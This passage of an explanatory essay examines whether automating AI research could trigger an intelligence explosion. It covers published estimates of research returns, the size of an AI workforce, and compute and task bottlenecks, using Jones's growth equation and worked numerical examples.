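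Diminishing returns are a more specific obstacle. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, since the easy discoveries would already have been made.

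Harder problems slow progress only if research effort fails to keep up. Chips kept improving at roughly the same pace from 1971 to 2014 because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold. Over the same period, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers grew in proportion to the transistor count, the workforce would have grown far more than the increasing difficulty required. Research on AI software may yield much less than research on chips did, and improvements may run out sooner. Still, the example shows that progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, is above 1.

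Thorstad also cites bottlenecks as a reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Such a limit rules out unlimited acceleration but not a very fast take-off, because research at ten times today's pace would produce a year's worth of progress in about five weeks. How much a bottleneck matters therefore depends mainly on how soon it would take effect.

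Any path to better AI will eventually reach physical limits. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom and that the chips' energy demands are already hard to meet. Chalmers agrees that there are limits, but sees little reason to think that evolution has brought human intelligence close to them. If he is right, these limits would eventually stop an intelligence explosion but leave plenty of room for one to begin.

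### What would be growing?

A claim that intelligence will double needs a measure of intelligence, and there is no accepted one for machines. Thorstad illustrates the problem with the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to this number, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which hardly anyone would accept. He also cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing power would have to grow far faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

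However, the result depends heavily on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds by ten, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chalmers, who supports the argument for an intelligence explosion, concedes that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one. Describing growth in intelligence as linear or exponential therefore means little without a defined unit.

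Chalmers avoids this problem by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument then depends on a specific ability that improves itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better ones. That ability must also be connected with something people care about, such as solving scientific problems. An explosion in programming would matter little if it brought no other abilities, and Chalmers treats the strength of the connection as an open question. Even a weak connection might be enough, since a superb programmer with no talent for science might still be able to write a program that is good at it.

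### Does intelligence depend on its environment?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC puzzle tests, rejected the idea of an explosion in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive more than a few days, because it evolved to control a human body in a human world. He also argued that most of what a person can do comes from outside the brain, from language, books, tools and other people. A child who grew up without them would show few of the abilities we call human intelligence.

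Chollet concluded that a better brain alone achieves little. He observed that people with exceptionally high IQs mostly lead ordinary lives, because their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own. New technology comes from civilisation as a whole, which has been improving its own tools for thousands of years without its progress becoming explosive. He thought that exponentially growing effort in science has produced roughly constant progress.

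The brain matters as well as the environment. A chimpanzee raised in a human home, surrounded by books and tools, does not learn physics. An AI would also begin with much of civilisation's written knowledge and access to the tools that human programmers use, rather than starting from nothing like a child without language.

Chollet's argument is much stronger against a single isolated genius than against a large population of AI researchers. If civilisations, not individuals, produce better technology, a sudden increase in the number of capable researchers should matter. His argument does suggest that the effects would be uneven across fields. An AI that works on AI can change a program, run it and see the result within its own digital environment, but in biology it would have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments.

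### A workforce that enlarges itself

The modern argument for an intelligence explosion centres on this growing population. Perhaps its most prominent recent statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Unlike Chalmers, they don't require it to end in superintelligence.

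Because companies could copy strong AI, it would enlarge the research workforce as soon as it arrived. The copies could work day and night, perhaps thinking much faster than people do. The larger workforce would find ways to make AI cheaper to run or more capable, which would enlarge the workforce again.

Older technologies have also had feedback loops. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips, but this isn't considered an explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the loop the technology itself carries out. When people do most of the research, better tools speed up only the part the tools do. As AI takes over more tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the research.

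The workforce of AI researchers, meaning AI systems that do research, could grow quickly. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test. At those rates, the same budget could run a hundred times as many AI researchers after eight months to a little over two years. Part of the fall in price comes from better hardware, so reaching that increase through software improvements alone would take longer. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

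Ord points out that models of this process show how the amount of AI labour grows, but don't explain how strong AI turns into superintelligence. The amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research, but each AI researcher may be no cleverer than before. Ord therefore calls the result a *labour explosion*. Measuring labour avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, because one can count the work done.

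The missing step is plausible, since many of the new researchers could work on making AI smarter, not just cheaper. For this reason, Ord regards the labour models as something like a lower bound. Chan and colleagues consider a case in which better software produces more capable systems instead of more copies. To fit it into the same equations, they have to assume that gains in capability increase the effective number of researchers proportionately, which is another form of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

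Chan and colleagues think AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and perhaps all of it. They describe the path from there to an explosion as coherent and consistent with the evidence, but they call that evidence preliminary and mixed, and they do not predict that an explosion will happen. Easy discoveries may run out, experiments may need more chips or data than companies have, some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs may set a minimum time for each generation. They conclude that governments should prepare before anyone knows how strong these obstacles are, because there may be little time afterwards.

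### How many AI researchers?

In a supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues estimate how large the first AI workforce could be. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, fragments that are usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly the length of a human working day. Dividing one number by the other gives the size of the workforce:

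10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million researchers, while leading AI companies now employ thousands. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the authors give a range from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. It might cost far more, especially at first, if it had to be much larger or think for much longer. The estimate also assumes that the company would use all of its capacity for running models on this AI, leaving none for paying customers. Some hypothetical figures show how much these two assumptions matter.

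| Assumption | Equivalent researchers |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 20 million |
| Only 5% of the capacity goes to research | 1 million |
| Expert-level AI costs 100 times as much to run | 200,000 |
| Both | 10,000 |

In the most pessimistic case, the AI workforce would not be overwhelmingly larger than the human one, but it would still be a large addition, and it would grow as the software became cheaper to run. An expensive first version would therefore probably delay the acceleration rather than prevent it.

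Quality is harder to allow for. The token count measures how much the models wrote, not how useful their work was, and those models did not yet equal human experts across AI research. The estimate assumes that each future AI worker would be as good as a top human researcher. If the AI fell short in some important way, such as choosing which problems to work on, greater numbers might not make up for it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an enormous crowd of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Conversely, if the systems became better than the best humans, each might do things that no number of human experts could.

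The estimate suggests that the supply of skilled researchers would stop being the main limit on AI progress soon after strong AI arrived. Twenty million researchers still wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster than a few thousand do, because many would duplicate one another's work and all of them would need chips for their experiments.

### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can enlarge its own workforce in ways other than improving software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ in how soon an improvement reaches the AI that made it.

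| Loop | What AI improves | Delay | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code on existing chips | Very short for many changes; months for a long training run | Unknown; ends when much better methods no longer exist |
| Chip design | How much computation each chip does | Months or longer to manufacture a new design | Large, but limited by the energy each calculation needs |
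| Chip production | How many chips exist | Often years to build a factory | Very large, limited by materials and energy |

The software loop is the main reason to expect a quick take-off. A company could put an improvement to use almost at once, on machines it already owned and without anyone else's help. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this loop because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion driven by software alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed, is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

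The software loop may also be the first to run out, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much, however good the program. Chip production has far more room to grow, because sunlight brings the Earth several thousand times as much energy as humanity now uses, and AI chips account for only a small part of that use. The Forethought paper estimates that the three loops together could raise *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better software, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before they reached physical limits. An estimate that far beyond experience can't be precise, but even a small fraction of such an increase would be enormous.

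The loops also strengthen one another. By Ord's formula, software that is ten times as efficient gives ten times as much AI labour, and adding ten times as many chips raises that to a hundred times as much. Some of that labour could go into designing chips, which AI already helps with, or into designing robots to build and run the factories. So if the software loop faded early, AI could still accelerate through hardware. The take-off would then start more slowly, since each round would wait for new chips or factories, and much of it would happen outside AI companies, in mines, power stations and factories in many countries.

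## When does AI-driven research accelerate, and when does it fade?

Each improvement in AI software enlarges the AI research workforce, but it also uses up a discovery, and the next one may be harder to make. Research accelerates if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is. To compare the two, researchers usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

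dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

### What the symbols mean

A is the level of technology, here the quality of AI software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure it by the computing power needed to train a model that performs at a given level. If training a 2025 model takes a third of the computing power that an equally good 2024 model took, software quality has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

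The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. Doubling the workforce, L, multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. The rate doubles if λ = 1, but rises to only about 1.4 times its original level if λ = 0.5, because people who work at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The effect of β is easiest to see with a fixed workforce. If β is 0, software that doubles in the first year doubles again in the second. If β is 1, it improves by the same absolute amount each year, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, so each doubling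 takes twice as long as the one before. If β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink each year.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose the research workforce doubles once and then stays the same size. The growth rate of software, A, immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ, and each later doubling of A lowers it by a factor of 2^β. After λ/β doublings of A, the growth rate is back where it started. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

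For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. That figure isn't directly comparable with estimates for AI software because, as Chan and colleagues point out, economists measured research effort in dollars, which buy equipment as well as labour. A software intelligence explosion would add only AI labour, and the return to labour alone is lower than the return to all inputs together.

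### AI labour in place of human labour

Once AI does all the research, cognitive labour (L) grows with the level of the software (A). Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), holding computing power constant and making L proportional to A.

If A measures how cheaply an AI runs, this proportionality follows directly from Ord's formula for AI labour. In symbols, L = kA, where k is the number of researchers per unit of software quality. Jones's equation then becomes:

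dA/dt = δ (kA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives:

growth rate of A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^λ. It also makes the next idea harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the growth rate rises and the next doubling takes less time. If the two are equal, every doubling takes the same time. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last.

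The table shows three invented cases. In each, the first doubling takes a year and λ is 0.8, and only β differs.

| | β = 1.3 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
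| Fifth doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total time to become 32 times better | 11 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

Even when r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. When r is above 1, the acceleration lasts only as long as r stays there, and physical limits would eventually bring r down. (Ord uses the letter r for a different exponent, so his values don't belong on this scale.)

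### Why full automation is not enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reject Good's conclusion that an intelligence explosion would be certain. Even if AI can do everything a human researcher can, the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI workforce.

They express the condition in terms of two feedback loops. In one, existing software directly affects how easy it is to make further improvements. In the other, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. They measure the strength of each loop as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the rate of improvement from a 1% rise in software quality. Without growth in human labour or computing power, progress accelerates only if the two elasticities add up to more than 1.

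In Jones's equation, the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β. If AI labour is proportional to A, the loop through AI research has a strength of λ. Their sum, 1 − β + λ, exceeds 1 only when λ exceeds β. Full automation creates the loop through AI research, but that loop may still be too weak for research to accelerate. If β is 1.3, the direct loop has a strength of −0.3, so the loop through AI research would need a strength of more than 1.3.

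Without AI researchers, only the direct loop would remain. Progress could then accelerate with a constant workforce only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues report that industries from farming to semiconductors are far from meeting this condition. Their tentative calibration for AI suggests that the combined loops are not yet strong enough for progress to accelerate, though they appear to be strengthening.

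Progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1, because automation could abruptly enlarge the workforce. Suppose human researchers double software quality every year, and automation then makes the workforce a hundred times larger. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, r is about 0.7, but progress immediately becomes ten times faster. The next doubling takes about five weeks, and each one after it takes about 15% longer than the last. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take two years instead of ten. Progress is then still 2.5 times as fast as before automation, and it takes about four more years to slow to the old pace.

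Whether r is above 1 therefore determines whether progress keeps speeding up after automation. The size of the first burst depends instead on λ and on how much research labour automation adds.

### Published estimates

Researchers can estimate r from history. For software to improve at a steady rate, the growth of the workforce, multiplied by λ, must match the growth of the software, multiplied by β. It follows that:

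r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research input

Tadepalli collects several estimates, including a range from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) and a figure for chess programs from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho's *Estimating idea production* (2024). The table adds Chan and colleagues' interval for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error.

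| Estimate | Field | Data or method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in several fields | How often software doubled, compared with growth in research input | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, for Forethought | Computer vision | Computer-vision data | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | Ratings of programs over time | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
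| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers published and average software progress | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Same | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Same | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% credible intervals, meaning that, given their assumptions and data, r has a 90% chance of lying within the range. The chess range is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the standard error Erdil and his co-authors reported.

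Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration. But only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and its lower bound is 1.07. The six estimates are also not fully independent, because two concern the same field, and Davidson and Ho each worked on more than one of the studies.

Chess has unusually good data because its programs have numerical ratings that researchers can follow from year to year. For the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress. The estimate of returns for chess has the narrowest range and the only central value below 1. However, chess is a narrow problem that programmers have worked on for decades, so its easy gains may have run out sooner than those in language models will. The chess estimate shows that returns below 1 are realistic for AI software, but it doesn't establish the returns for the systems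 that would do AI research.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, which measures research input by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. They put the continuous annual growth rates at 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for computing power. In everyday terms, software became about three times as efficient each year, while the staff grew 2.3-fold and the computing power 3.7-fold. Based on how OpenAI divides its research spending, they give computing power about two-thirds of the weight. If staff gets the remaining third, the calculation is:

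r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This value of r is just below the threshold, but a small change in the inputs could push it above. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of software progress, in which the computing power needed to train a model of given ability halves every 4.5 months. That is a continuous growth rate of about 1.85 a year, and putting it into the same formula raises r to 1.6. Current estimates of how fast AI software is improving disagree too much to establish which side of the threshold r is on.

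### How long would the acceleration take?

Chan and colleagues work through an example of how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the current pace.

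| Software doublings completed | Time since full automation | Speed of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 10.6 months | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 14.1 months | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 16.1 months | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 17.3 months | 11.4 times |

Progress becomes ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which they calculate would take about 17 months. The first three doublings take more than half of that time, when the acceleration is still modest, and the last two together take just over a month.

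The time a tenfold acceleration takes is proportional to the length of the first doubling. Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.1 a year gives a first doubling of about 7.6 months, so with the same λ and β, the tenfold acceleration would take about 29 months.

The time to a tenfold acceleration is even more sensitive to r. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 1.89, the central estimate for language models, it takes about 9 months. It takes about 5 months at the top of the language-model interval and about 7 years at the bottom, where r is 1.07. In the 7-year case, software quality would have to improve by a factor of about 100 trillion before progress became ten times faster, and it would very likely reach some limit first. An r of 1.07 would count as an explosion by the usual test, but the acceleration would be so slow that other obstacles would probably matter more.

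### The same r can give different speeds

Whether research accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. Halving both parameters in Chan and colleagues' example leaves r at 1.39 but cuts the difference from 0.39 to 0.195. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months instead of 17. The table shows the effect for several values of λ, with r held fixed and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

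| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software improvement before progress is ten times faster | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 87% | 130,000-fold | 32 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 15-million-fold | 44 months |

The required software improvement varies far more than the time does. Suppose software on a fixed stock of chips can improve at most a thousandfold. Before reaching that limit, progress would speed up nearly fifteenfold in the first case but only about fourfold in the third. Two people could therefore agree on r and on how much room for improvement remains, yet disagree about whether the acceleration would be dramatic.

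This matters because the λ in the example is probably too high. At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That conflicts with the usual assumption that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, which would put λ at 1 or below. Tadepalli, for instance, caps λ at 1. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too poor to estimate the exponents separately and hope that the ratio is more reliable. If they are right, the data are better evidence of whether progress would accelerate than of how fast.

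If λ is at most 1 and r is still 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes at least 23 months, which is longer than Chan and colleagues' figure but very fast by historical standards.

However, the example starts from today's pace, as if automation at first only replaced the existing researchers. If companies could run far more AI researchers than they now have human ones, progress would speed up immediately, before the feedback loop had any effect, and the time would be shorter. With λ at 0.5, a workforce a hundred times larger would make progress ten times faster. With λ at 1, a workforce ten times larger would have the same effect.

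The same calculation shows why the equation can't be right for very large workforces. If the workforce grew 10,000-fold, as the estimate of 20 million AI researchers could imply, and λ were 1.40, progress would become about 400,000 times faster, and AI software would double in quality every thirty seconds. No one could run the necessary experiments in that time. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even an infinite number of copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

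Jones's equation has no limit on how much research can go on at once. He wrote it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve growth by orders of magnitude. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the benefit of extra research depends on how good the software already is, so that a sudden large increase in researchers can't achieve everything at once. This is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill note that its parameters are harder to estimate.

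### Counting research effort

The weakest part of the estimates may be how they measure research effort. For their main estimates, Ho and Whitfill count papers in each field instead of researchers, which gives more weight to productive researchers. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of distinct authors.) The count misses people who train models without publishing and ideas that come from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer uses *residual connections*, which let information skip over layers of a neural network and owe much to work in computer vision.

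Leaving some researchers out of the count doesn't bias the estimate of r if their numbers grow at the same rate as those of the researchers counted, because the calculation uses only growth. If the rates differ, the estimate is wrong. Suppose software quality doubles ten times while the number of papers in a field, used as the measure of research effort, doubles eight times. The estimate of r is then 1.25. If the total effort behind those gains doubled only five times, the true value is 2, and if it doubled twelve times, the true value is 0.83.

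Counting OpenAI's staff and computing power avoids the problem with papers but leaves out everyone who works elsewhere, including the academics whose research often inspires OpenAI's. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r. They also mention a possible objection, that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful because nobody has shown that they work in the largest models.

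### Cheaper training is not the same as more researchers

The estimates also track only how much computing power it takes to *train* a model of a given ability. The feedback loop depends most directly on how much it takes to *use* one, because that affects how many AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether research effort improves the two at similar rates.

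More efficient training can still increase the effective workforce by making each AI researcher more capable, but L = kA then assumes that the effective workforce grows in proportion to training efficiency, which is questionable. If it grows more slowly, as A^c with c below 1, research accelerates only if c × r > 1. With r at 1.39, c must exceed 0.72, so each doubling of training efficiency must multiply the effective workforce by at least 1.65.

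The true value of c could be well above that if quality matters much more than numbers in research. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than training efficiency. In that case, using A to measure intelligence would give a lower r.

### Software and computing power grew together

Companies also used far more computing power each year during the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains when companies train models with a great deal of computing power but relatively small gains otherwise. If the stock of chips stopped growing, such discoveries would bring smaller gains, and r would be lower than the historical estimates.

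Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI depends heavily on which inputs are counted. Crediting all software progress to staff gives an r of 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3. Counting the growth of computing power as well lowers it to 0.96. Even the lower figure applies only if both inputs keep growing, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to rely on AI labour alone.

Other omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, along with better software for connecting models to tools. Ho and Whitfill assumed that software had improved at a constant rate, which would miss any acceleration since reasoning models arrived. Nobody has measured most of these biases, so there is no good way to add them up.

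Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical work on the existing data would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. Among other things, they propose testing how much past software progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. A commenter on the forum copy of their article doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying what prevents AI from doing particular research tasks. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders could then at least measure research inputs directly instead of inferring them from published papers.

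## What could hold the acceleration back?

In Jones's equation, adding researchers always speeds up progress. But AI researchers, whether human or artificial, also need chips for their experiments and data for their models. They have to divide the work among themselves, and AI may remain unable to do some of it. Any of these constraints could weaken the feedback loop even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

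A constraint would either stop the acceleration or only delay it, depending on whether better AI relieves it. Suppose research can go at most ten times faster while some input stays fixed. If AI can neither increase that input nor find a way around it, the acceleration ends when research reaches that speed. If every improvement in AI raises the limit, progress can keep accelerating, though perhaps more slowly.

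### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests at once. A larger workforce might compensate by designing and choosing its experiments more carefully, but it would still have to test its ideas, and that may take a great deal of computing power.

Economists describe this trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarcer input limits output. At σ = 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The table shows an invented case in which labour and computing power start with equal weight and only labour grows.

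| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | Just under 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. It uses 27 annual observations of staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is based on how companies respond to prices. If they buy much more computing power per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to chips, the two are probably substitutes; if the mix hardly changes, they are probably complements.

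Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured raw computing power. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to chip prices leads companies to use about 28% more computing power per researcher. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more of these large experiments.

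The two results differ because chips became cheaper while the leading models became larger. If computation costs half as much but a leading model needs ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies bought more computing power as it got cheaper, as if they were substituting it for researchers. But full-size experiments got more expensive, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace those experiments.

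In the notation of Jones's equation, their conditions for a software intelligence explosion are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so each discovery makes the next one easier |

If labour's weight is one-third, the middle condition requires r to exceed 3, well above every central estimate for AI software. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would let progress accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. A σ below 1 would therefore stop a software intelligence explosion, though perhaps not immediately. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection, that the acceleration could last only until computing power became the bottleneck.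 In a forum discussion, Whitfill suggested that σ might start above 1 and later fall below it, so that an explosion would begin and then fizzle out.

Neither estimate of σ is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what a company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a company could run therefore hardly varies in their data, and they warn that the estimate for such experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development computing power going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

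The higher estimate is also sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. The estimate for full-size experiments stayed near or below zero in all their checks. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

### Could small experiments be enough?

If researchers could predict a large model's behavior from much smaller models, they would need few full-size experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could plausibly improve these methods. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works as the largest models keep growing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that limited computing power would slow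 progress but that there are plausible ways round it.

If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this fixed advantage would make research faster but wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep progress accelerating, the experiments would have to keep shrinking, from a thousandth of full size to a millionth and beyond, fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

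More efficient training algorithms wouldn't by themselves remove the limit on full-size experiments. They reduce the compute needed for small and large training runs by the same proportion, so a company that uses the savings to train a more powerful model can run no more experiments at the new full size than it could at the old one.

A shortage of chips for experiments is therefore one of the few obstacles that could stop a software-driven acceleration outright. It would if σ is below 1 and AI can't keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests, but nobody has good evidence on either condition.

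### Tasks only people can do

AI might also take over research unevenly, writing all the code and running every experiment while people still had to decide which questions were worth asking. Jones's equation can't represent this because it adds all research labour together. Tadepalli objects that, according to the equation, enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford.

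Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. *Capability*, written α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is the output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Unlike in everyday usage, getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency rather than capability, even if the work is now better than any human's.

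The human tasks put a ceiling on research output. Suppose AI labour is unlimited. People would then leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the rest, so if AI can do half the tasks, each remaining one gets twice as many people, and if AI can do 90%, each gets ten times as many. In this model, σ measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. If σ is 0, research can go only as fast as its slowest task, so total output can rise to 2 or 10 times the human level. With a higher σ, plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work. The general formula is:

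maximum research output = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) × human level

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.56. The ceiling is then about 6 times the human level (2^2.56) when half the tasks are automated, and about 370 times (10^2.56) when 90% are.

| Tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 1,100 |
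| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 1.1 million |

Nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks. The values of 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67 come from models of how AI would affect the wider economy. At 90% automation, the ceiling is eleven times higher if σ is 0.67 than if it is 0.5, so it is hard to say how much the remaining human tasks would limit progress.

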